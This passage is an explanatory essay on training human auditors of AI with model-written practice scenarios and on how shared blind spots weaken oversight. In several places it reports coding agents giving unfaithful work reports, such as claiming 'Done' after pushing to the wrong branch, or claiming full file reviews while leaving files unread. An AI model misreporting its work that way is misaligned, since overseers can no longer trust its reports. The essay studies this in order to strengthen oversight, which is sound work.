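# Can AI-generated practice scenarios train human auditors without passing on the model's blind spots?

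## What it means to train auditors on scenarios written by AI

In AI auditing, a person (the auditor) gives inputs to an AI system (the audited model) and looks for failures in how it responds. Some auditors are specialists inside AI companies. Some belong to red teams, groups that attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses. Others are ordinary users. In *WeAudit* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues had 45 users search an image generator's output for harm and bias over three weeks.

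Auditors need practice, and a language model can write practice cases cheaply and in almost any number. A model used this way is a scenario generator, and each made-up case on which a trainee practises finding or judging failures is a practice scenario. The generator will get some cases wrong and leave out some kinds of failure, and trainees may pick up these errors and gaps. If the audited model has the same weaknesses, the trainees may overlook the same failures it does, in which case a human audit protects less than it seems to.

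### Checking whether "Done" is true

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks on its own, editing files and running commands, and then writes a short report. The transcript is the full log of what it did. One auditing job is to check the report against the transcript and find claims that the transcript does not support.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from the logs of real programmers. A developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes awaiting approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main copy, so the pull request was never updated. To catch this,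 an auditor has to compare the branch the agent pushed to with the one the pull request tracked, and nothing in the tests or the report suggests doing so. Experienced people have habits that make this harder to catch. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use such agents heavily and found that they treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

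False reports of this sort are common. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 sampled reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, set twelve models to review collections of files and found that in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In four out of five of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues had also planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these faults, while agents that had looked into every file missed 32%.

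Even if real failures are this common, trainees who practised only on real transcripts would see few examples of some types. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues sorted into types, 235 overstated success, while only three credited information to the wrong source. Other failures are rare overall. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes building software to find faults in AI tests. The team found so few clear violations in their development transcripts that they created extra ones, which they left out of the final evaluation.

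Real transcripts are also hard to obtain. The sessions that Yang and colleagues studied come only from public projects, and 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the researchers' own company, because confidentiality agreements and proprietary work made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. Real transcripts lack an answer key, the record of what is wrong in a case. Creating one is slow and sometimes impossible. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because they could not tell from the logs what had happened.

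Invented cases avoid these problems, at least in principle. They expose no client's secrets, and whoever plants a fault knows where it is. They also make it possible to prepare for a failure that nobody has yet observed, which *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives as its reason for training an automatic detector on written examples. *BugSpotter* (2024) offers some evidence of quality. In its classroom experiment, students performed about as well on debugging exercises from a language model as on an instructor's exercises for the same problems. This result concerns the difficulty of the exercises and doesn't show how much students learned from them.

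### How a scenario is made, and where the generator's limits enter

Making a practice scenario takes four steps: choosing a type of failure, writing the case, setting the answer key and giving the trainee feedback. Tools for most of this already exist. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 500 transcripts of AI agents misbehaving. Researchers specify the setting, the user's task and the agent's improper aim. One model writes the transcript, a second judges whether it looks real, and the draft is revised until it passes. A final step marks where the misconduct occurs. The transcripts were made to test models, so a course for people would need to add the feedback.

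Suppose a training team wants to teach the "Done" job this way and starts by asking a model for forty ways an agent can falsely claim to have finished. The list will probably include tests that never ran and files that nobody opened, but it may well omit a successful push to the wrong copy of the project. That would be a coverage gap, a kind of real failure that is absent from the practice scenarios, so trainees learn nothing about it. The cause is often a blind spot, a kind of failure that the generator does not recognise or does not produce when asked for examples. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Denny and Rogalska (2024) found that models asked to put errors into code produced an implausible mix, including many errors that real students would be unlikely to make. The mix became realistic once the researchers supplied descriptions of common errors and their usual frequencies. This remedy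 only partly helps auditors, because somebody has to know the frequencies first.

The instructions given to a model can also make its output differ from real cases. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models for programs with exactly one logical error each, although real students also handed in programs with several faults.

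The second step, writing the case, can introduce two problems. One is a false statement about how the world works. In the "Done" scenario, the generator might invent a log that wrongly shows a push to the main project updating a pull request tracked in someone else's copy. A trainee who learns that rule will keep approving work with the real failure long after the course ends. This is an inherited error, a wrong judgement that a person learns from a machine and repeats without it. The danger is realistic, because 17 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified were incorrect rules about how a tool or piece of code behaves, which agents stated during real work. Running the commands would expose most such mistakes, but a log that a model writes without running them has no such check.

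The other problem is an artefact cue, a feature that marks generated cases but not real ones. Invented logs may be too tidy, with no abandoned commands or irrelevant warnings, or the false claim may always be in the last line. Trainees can then score well by spotting these cues, which won't help them with real transcripts. In *OSynth* (2026), transcription professionals who correctly picked out synthetic excerpts of meeting transcripts pointed to over-explicit agendas, almost no overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic. A language model shown whole transcripts one at a time labelled 41 of 50 synthetic ones as real, so having a second model check for realism, as the pipeline above does, is weak protection.

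Trainees can learn to detect faults by when they appear rather than by how they are worded. The classroom tool in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) plants false answers so that pupils learn to notice them, but it plants them only when a pupil's chatbot settings score poorly for clarity or coherence. A pupil could reasonably conclude that careful settings prevent false answers, which is not true of chatbots in general.

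The third step risks producing a wrong answer key. A model that sets the key may take the word "Done" after 225 passing tests as success, and a trainee who spots the wrong destination would then lose the mark. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of whether customer-service agents had finished their tasks. No arrangement scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and confident closing language made the judges more likely to accept a task as complete whether or not it was. Those judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models do better but are still not safe to rely on. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when it followed a procedure based on their list of error types.

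An answer key doesn't have to depend on a model's opinion. Smyth and colleagues used only the log to compute which files an agent had opened, and before any run they wrote down each planted defect and the lines needed to see it. But they added a defect to their list only after a model, given just the relevant files, had reported it. This is a sensible way to check that a defect can be found, but it excludes any defect that no available model can see, so securing the key this way can widen the coverage gap.

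Feedback, the last step, can repeat errors from the earlier steps and add new ones. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), about 7% of a model's comments on statistics answers contained errors. Ten comments marked 0.3021 euro as wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure. A student can spot that mistake. Praise for a wrong answer is worse because students find it harder to detect, according to earlier research cited in *Beyond Correctness* (2025). A trainee who accepts the false "Done" and is told that this was correct has no reason to check again.

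### Who writes the cases

Accountants in a similar situation follow the rule that nobody should audit their own work. The rule guards against what they call a self-review threat, the risk that people will not properly evaluate a judgement that they or their firm made earlier. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a listed American company from also keeping its books. Even an honest accountant who misread a lease when drawing up the accounts is likely to misread it the same way when checking them. If errors in the work and in the check were independent, the chance of missing something twice would be the product of the two separate chances. Anything the work and the check have in common tends to raise that chance.

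A human auditor of an AI system looks independent by this standard. Training can reduce that independence, and how much may depend on where the scenarios come from.

In the closest arrangement, the audited model writes the practice scenarios itself. An experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows the risk. Researchers trained models to persuade, saved copies at several stages, and asked each copy whether fabricated claims were true evidence. The fabrications became more obvious as training went on, yet later copies were worse at recognising the same fabrications. Such a model could fill a practice scenario with falsehoods and leave them out of the answer key. Self-review does less harm when something outside the model determines what is correct. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had one model write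 programs and plant bugs in them, but showed students a bug only if the program still ran and failed hidden tests.

The generator may instead be related to the audited model, such as an earlier version, a smaller model from the same family or a model trained on its outputs. Different product names make the two look independent when they share much of their training. The saved copies in the persuasion experiment were related in this way, and a later copy judged an earlier one's fabrications worse than the earlier copy did. A model can also influence scenarios it didn't write. Smyth and colleagues designed their scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and warn that this may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

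The obvious precaution is to use an unrelated generator from another developer. The detector study mentioned above did this, using Claude Sonnet 5 to write examples for use on Qwen3.8-27B. This removes self-review in the strict sense, but models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text and may share habits of style, so artefact cues may remain. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes of its own artificial attack messages that a generator from a different family avoids the problem of a model recognising its own writing, but regularities common to machine-written text can remain.

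### The state of direct evidence

An experiment with three groups of auditors would settle the question. One group would train on generated scenarios, another would train on real cases, and the third would get no training. All three would then take a held-out test, which uses cases that neither the trainees nor the generator has seen. These cases would come from real failures. The results would measure transfer, the extent to which a skill gained in practice works on real or new cases. They would also reveal negative training, where people do worse on the real task than if they had had no training. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have done this with auditors of AI.

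The study by Pădurean and colleagues comes closest. In an introductory programming course, 917 students repaired AI-written code that contained either the model's own mistakes or planted bugs. On the first faulty program, 90% of students' first responses succeeded when the bug was planted, compared with 51% when the mistake was the model's own. Among students who edited the code, the median edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions) was 4 for planted bugs and 24 for the model's own mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues do not treat the gap in success as a causal effect, because bugs were planted only in programs that already worked. Still, the results suggest that planted bugs gave students practice in smaller repairs than the model's own mistakes require. The study had no later test on real failures and no untrained group.

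In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested twenty participants before and after they studied machine-written descriptions of where a language model tends to succeed or fail. Eighteen became better at predicting the model's failures, but the group got worse in four subject areas. Accuracy on moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit. Both rounds used the same questions, so the study cannot show whether the training helps with new cases. Participants also learned rules about a model rather than practising finding faults.

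Other studies lack one half of this design or the other. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a cyber-defence exercise in which six teams faced both human-written and AI-generated attacks, but it compared the two only through a questionnaire about how the training felt. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues studied 71 people doing actual audits with a scenario generator. Average attack success rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with this help, but the study did not test what the auditors could do once the generator was gone. The need for training is clearer. Players of the game in *RogueAI* (2026) had to say which of two AI agents was deceiving them, and they were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a review of AI in intelligence work, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), describes human oversight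 as "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible practice in its field.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from people learning other skills: medical students practicing with AI-written patients, airport screeners looking for planted weapons, and pilots in simulators. None of these matches the auditor's position exactly. For instance, a flight simulator can teach a pilot something false about an aircraft, but an auditor's practice scenarios may be written by the same AI the auditor is learning to check.

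## The probability that a model and its auditor miss the same thing

An audit fails when the model makes a mistake and the auditor misses it. Multiplying the model's average error rate by the auditor's average miss rate understates how often this happens if the model errs mostly on the cases where the auditor is weakest.

### The formula

Let x be one case, such as a coding job with its transcript and final report. Let m(x) be the chance that the model errs on x, and h(x) the chance that the auditor misses the error if there is one. The chance that case x ends with an undetected error is m(x)h(x). The overall rate of undetected errors is E[m(x)h(x)], where E is the average across all cases, weighted by how often each occurs in real use.

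Covariance measures whether m and h rise and fall together from case to case. For each case, take the distance of m from its average, multiply it by the distance of h from its own average, and average the results:

Cov(m,h) = E[(m − E[m])(h − E[h])]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[mh] − E[m]E[h], so

E[m(x)h(x)] = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m,h)

The product E[m]E[h] is the rate of shared misses we'd expect if the model's errors and the auditor's misses were unrelated. A positive covariance adds to this rate. A good course should aim for a negative covariance, which means the auditor tends to miss less where the model errs more.

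The idea comes from software engineering, where people hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analysed how often such versions would fail together. Its central insight was that some inputs are harder than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives a compact version of the argument. If θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, two separately written programs both fail at the rate E[θ]² + Var(θ). Unless every input is equally hard, the variance, Var(θ), is positive, and the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never speak to each other.

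*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. This is the version that applies to a person checking an AI system.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had already applied it to a specialist reading breast X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious features. They noted that a reader who looks at the marks before deciding may judge the X-ray differently from a reader working alone, so combining separate tests of the reader and the software could mislead. An auditor who has just read an agent's confident "Done" is in a similar position, so h(x) has to be measured on the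 model's actual output, with its persuasive wording left in.

### How training can make an audit worse

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of the covariance. Suppose that 90% of coding jobs are of common kinds, and the model errs on 2% of them. The other 10% are of rare kinds, like the pull request that tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the model errs on 20% of them. An untrained auditor misses 40% of the errors in both groups. The table compares this auditor with three trained ones.

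| Practice | Misses, common cases | Misses, rare cases | Average miss rate | E[m]E[h] | Covariance | Undetected errors, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.52% | 0 | 1.52% |
| Common cases only | 10% | 40% | 13% | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.98% |
| Common cases, plus a false lesson about rare ones | 10% | 80% | 17% | 0.65% | 1.13% | 1.78% |
| Both kinds, taught correctly | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 0 | 0.38% |

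If the auditor practices only on common cases, undetected errors fall by about a third, from 1.52% to 0.98% of cases. Correct practice on both common and rare cases would cut them by three quarters. The reduction is smaller with common cases alone because the auditor's performance on rare cases doesn't change.

If the scenarios also teach that a push to the wrong copy of the project is fine, the auditor learns to accept errors in the rare cases, and the miss rate there rises to 80%. Undetected errors rise to 1.78%, which is worse than with no training. Yet the auditor's average miss rate over all cases falls from 40% to 17%, which would look like success. The average is misleading because it weights every case equally, while more than half of the model's errors fall in the rare tenth of cases. The auditor's miss rate over the errors the model makes rises from 40% to 47%.

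So a coverage gap limits what training can achieve, while an inherited error can make it do more harm than good, depending on the error rates. In this example, the course would do net harm only if the miss rate on rare cases exceeded 67%. If the model erred on 10% of rare cases instead of 20%, even the auditor who had learned the false lesson would let through fewer errors than an untrained one (0.98% of cases against 1.12%). A training team therefore needs a rough idea of how often each kind of failure occurs, which it can get only from real incidents.

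A test written by the same generator would reveal neither problem. If the generator writes only common cases, all three trained auditors miss 10% of the errors on the test and get the same mark. If it writes some rare cases but gives them wrong answers in the key, the auditor who learned the false lesson scores higher than one who spots the failure.

A second auditor helps less if both auditors took the same course. Popov and Littlewood proved a similar result for software, showing that debugging two programs with the same set of tests makes them more likely to fail together than debugging each with its own set. Suppose a course has an even chance of including a certain failure, and that auditors miss it 10% of the time if they practised on it and 90% if they did not. Two auditors from separately written courses would both miss it 25% of the time. Two from the same course would both miss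 it 41% of the time, because an omission affects both. Popov and Littlewood suggest that their model could also describe a wrong instruction sent to every team, which would make all the programs fail on the inputs it concerns. A whole class of auditors who inherited the same error would likewise fail together.

### Programs written separately still fail together

The formula doesn't give the size of the covariance. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that it isn't safe to assume failures are independent, and that the degree of dependence is hard to assess. The best-known attempt to test for independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

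Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered the same faults out of all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

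Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have been expected on about 127 inputs, according to the software-engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

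About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred in programs from both universities. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at a chosen point is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group contained several of the shared faults.

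The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year. Supporters of the voting method attacked the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson claimed only that using several versions may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it is useless.

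The finding also holds for AI forty years later. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the run of a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

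Most of the failures came from one mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Some agents avoided it, and none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

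Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They take this as good evidence for voting, but it is weaker than it looks, because a single very bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures and the other two members of a group can easily outvote it. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that two of the three members share, and the worst 5% of groups each still failed on 419 inputs.

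If one of these agents wrote the practice scenarios for audit training and another wrote the code under audit, a generator that mistook the wrong circle for the right one would produce an answer key that marks the faulty program as correct. The trainee might well agree, since people also got the geometry wrong in 1986. Some cases are hard for everyone, so the covariance between model and auditor may be positive before training starts. The table's assumption that an untrained auditor does equally well on common and rare cases is therefore probably too optimistic.

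### How much language models share their errors

The two programming experiments concern one task, but much broader measurements are available for question answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from models on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

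Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

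Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers designed a measure that removes this effect. It subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible value of that difference. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands.

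Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without a key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after they controlled for those models' accuracy. A generator that sets answer keys from its own knowledge does the same job as these judges.

Both studies used older models, but stronger models still seem to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference answers in the test, which make three correct models look as if they share an error.

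Hossain and colleagues also compared pairs of models within a larger set of six. Pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40, so using a model from another company apparently did not lower the correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest.

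Adding more models is a weak remedy for shared blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Some models correlate only weakly with each other, but a low correlation on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a low correlation on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. But when *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of real events, the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

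### Using another company's model as the generator

Beyond ruling out self-review, an unrelated generator probably brings little gain, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and counted the false claims that both accepted. For two such judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, the joint rate is

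p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the earlier formula with the covariance written out for judgements that are either right or wrong. Choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

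A generator's error rate can matter more than its model family. Suppose the audited model is wrong on 20% of a set of claims. If a generator is also wrong on 20%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.26, both are wrong on 8.2% of the claims. If the generator is wrong on only 10%, both are wrong on 6.3%, even with a higher correlation of 0.36. A training team would do better to run the audited model and several candidate generators on the same cases, whose answers were established by other means, and count the cases that each generator and the audited model both get wrong.

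Another option is to use a weaker model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, which makes them too unreliable to set answer keys. They might still be useful for suggesting kinds of failure that a leading model leaves out, provided someone checks the suggestions.

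All of these figures describe models answering questions or judging answers. Writing practice cases is a different task, because a model may recognise a kind of failure but never write a case that contains it. The correlations are therefore better evidence about wrong answer keys than about coverage gaps, which researchers have to measure in the generated cases. The correlations also do not measure how readily trainees adopt the generator's wrong judgements. If trainees ignored them, even a perfect correlation between the two models would do no harm.

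Gorbett and colleagues point out that two parties cannot share more errors than the more accurate of them makes. An answer key that is wrong in 1% of cases can therefore share an error with the audited model in at most 1% of cases, even if the key came from a closely related model. In coding scenarios, running the commands and recording what happens can bring the key close to that accuracy. But a correct key doesn't help with failures that appear in none of the scenarios.

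## What AI-written practice cases get wrong and leave out

Most of the researchers who have closely read AI-generated cases for errors and gaps work in medical education, where teachers already use language models to write imaginary patients. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies of such material in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*. The cases were usually plausible and clearly organised, but factual errors, shallow realism and bias were recurring problems.

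A medical case resembles an audit scenario in that the trainee has to use a written record to work out what is wrong. But medicine has treatment guidelines and disease statistics to check the cases against. Auditors of AI have few comparable references, so they would find similar faults harder to notice.

### Leukaemia cases from four models

*Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations* (Farrag, El-Zeiny and Ali, 2026) reports the most detailed inspection of AI-written practice cases. In spring 2025, pharmacy students at Cairo University worked through simulated leukaemia cases with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro or DeepSeek V2. About half the sessions covered acute myeloid leukaemia, which needs urgent chemotherapy and a series of decisions that depend on the patient's genes and response to treatment. The rest covered chronic myeloid leukaemia, which is usually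 managed with long-term tablets and regular monitoring. The researchers gave the students a prompt instructing the model to follow a particular treatment guideline, cite the relevant section and keep related diseases out of the case.

Three experts rated each of the 103 session transcripts from 1 to 5 on twelve points. To pass on accuracy, a session needed an average of at least 4 on each of four points. Clinical reasoning had the same rule, and teaching design had a looser one. Only 53 sessions (51.5%) passed in all three areas. The models did worse on accuracy, where 58.3% of sessions passed, than on reasoning (81.6%) or teaching design (82.5%). The looser rule can't explain the whole difference, because reasoning was held to the same rule as accuracy.

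The experts found drug errors in 41 sessions and departures from the guidelines in 35. Nine sessions contained fabricated evidence, including invented data from a "RELMAZA trial" and a false claim that the drug gilteritinib had succeeded in MORPHO, a real trial with a negative result. Four of the acute sessions included material from related conditions despite the instruction not to. Some errors affected the answer key directly. One model called a test result "optimal" when the result meant that treatment had failed, and one multiple-choice question had no correct option.

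The coverage gaps were just as serious. All 50 acute patients were aged between 42 and 47 and had the same symptoms, although most people with this disease are much older. All 53 chronic cases were in the early phase of the disease, so no student met a patient in either of the advanced phases. Yet 97% of the sessions were judged plausible, and a reviewer who read one case at a time would have had no reason to object. The prompts may have caused some of these gaps. The researchers drafted them with Gemini and did not try alternatives, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompts from the tendencies of the four models.

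The study detected no link between students' satisfaction and the experts' ratings of quality. On a five-point scale comparing the AI session with a traditional case study, students whose session had failed on accuracy rated its realism 2.86 on average, against 3.15 for those whose session had passed, a difference that chance could easily produce. Students whose session had failed on clinical reasoning gave slightly higher ratings for confidence (3.47 against 3.11), but this difference was not statistically significant either. With about a hundred students, and only 19 sessions that failed on reasoning, the study could have missed a moderate link, so it doesn't prove that students can't recognise a bad case. But a training team shouldn't treat good feedback from trainees as evidence that its scenarios are correct.

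The pass rate is less certain than it looks because the three experts were the study's own authors, had helped design the prompts and the rating scheme, and knew which model had produced each session. Outside reviewers might have been stricter or more lenient.

### Patients who are too typical

Some faults appear only when researchers count hundreds of cases. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 short cases about 18 conditions, and compared the patients with US disease statistics. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44 points with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found 15 points for GPT-4, so models that reason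 before they answer did no better.

The models tended to exaggerate real differences. For example, if a disease was more common in one sex, that sex made up too large a share of the cases. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases and found statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without figures. The model then chose a patient to match. This is a sensible way to write one typical case, but when it is repeated for a thousand cases, almost all of them are typical.

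A check for repeated wording would not have revealed the problem, since fewer than 0.1% of the pairs that Docking and colleagues compared were near-duplicates. The practice cases in an audit course could also be alike in ways that their wording hides. A generator asked for forty false reports by coding agents might write forty in which the agent claims to have run tests that it never ran, with only the file names and programming language changed.

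An audit's independence depends partly on whether the missing cases are also the ones the model handles badly. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) examined both problems, which few studies have done. They found that 90% of GPT-4's heart-failure patients were male, compared with about 50% in reality. GPT-4o was more balanced overall, but 93% of its heart-attack patients were male, compared with 61% in reality.

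Krieger and colleagues then gave GPT-4o 50 real patient notes, each in a male and a female version, and asked for the likely diagnoses. The model was less accurate on the female version of eight notes and on the male version of three. So GPT-4o left women out of many practice cases and was somewhat worse at diagnosing them. Trainees who practiced only on its cases would probably become more likely to make mistakes where the model does. The evidence is thin, because the notes came from a single hospital database and most of the differences were small.

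### Why some studies find far fewer errors

*Novel Evaluation Metric and Quantified Performance of ChatGPT-4 Patient Management Simulations* (Scherr, Spina and colleagues, 2025) judged all 360 of its simulations of an acute asthma attack medically accurate. This task was much easier than the leukaemia one, because treatment for an asthma attack follows a short, well-established sequence that probably appeared often in the model's training data. Difficulty also seems to have mattered in Cairo, where 62% of the chronic sessions passed but only 40% of the acute ones did, which involve more branching decisions.

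The studies also used different criteria. Scherr and colleagues checked whether the medical statements were right, whereas Farrag and colleagues required high marks on four points. The asthma study covered a single condition with two scripted courses of treatment, and did not measure how much the patients varied. Its perfect score is good evidence that a model can write accurate cases about a simple, familiar problem, but it doesn't measure coverage.

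Even in these simulations, ChatGPT often gave away the right answers too early. It was instructed to hold them back until the end, and did so in 87% of the simulations where the tester chose correct treatments, but in only 24% of those where the tester added an unnecessary antibiotic. An audit trainee could come to rely on the model to object to a mistake immediately, and would have no such signal when reading a real transcript.

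Giving a model source material can make its cases more accurate. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, researchers gave GPT-4 a medical textbook before asking it to write cases about common conditions, some with deliberately wrong advice. The researchers and a physician checked the reference diagnoses and found nothing to correct.

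Accurate cases can still leave things out. *Evaluating AI-Generated Geriatric Case Studies for Interprofessional Education* (Ruggiano, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 cases about older patients written by five chatbots. Reviewers found most of them accurate, and the patients included 26 women and 24 men. But no case involved COVID-19, none identified a patient as gay or transgender, and almost all took place in hospitals, clinics or similar settings. The study did not compare them with cases written by teachers, which may also have had gaps.

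Newer models have replaced every model named in these studies. Current ones probably make fewer factual errors, but the results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are a reason not to assume that coverage improves at the same rate. Tests of GPT-5, which is itself no longer current, are too narrow to settle the matter. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* (2026), eight radiologists judged images that GPT-5 had made for teaching about children's head and neck scans. Only 4 of 22 scenarios had an image that more than three quarters of them agreed was good enough to use. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* (2026) concerns written material, but it relies on students' ratings and compares just one GPT-5 case with one by a clinician, which is too few to reveal a coverage gap.

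### Why models repeat themselves

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far, which already favours familiar text. Developers then usually add preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters tend to prefer answers to which the model gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

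This training can also turn a modest preference into near-uniformity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters disagree, a model can produce the majority's choice far more often than the size of the majority would justify. For two possible outputs, A and B, the standard method leads to

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

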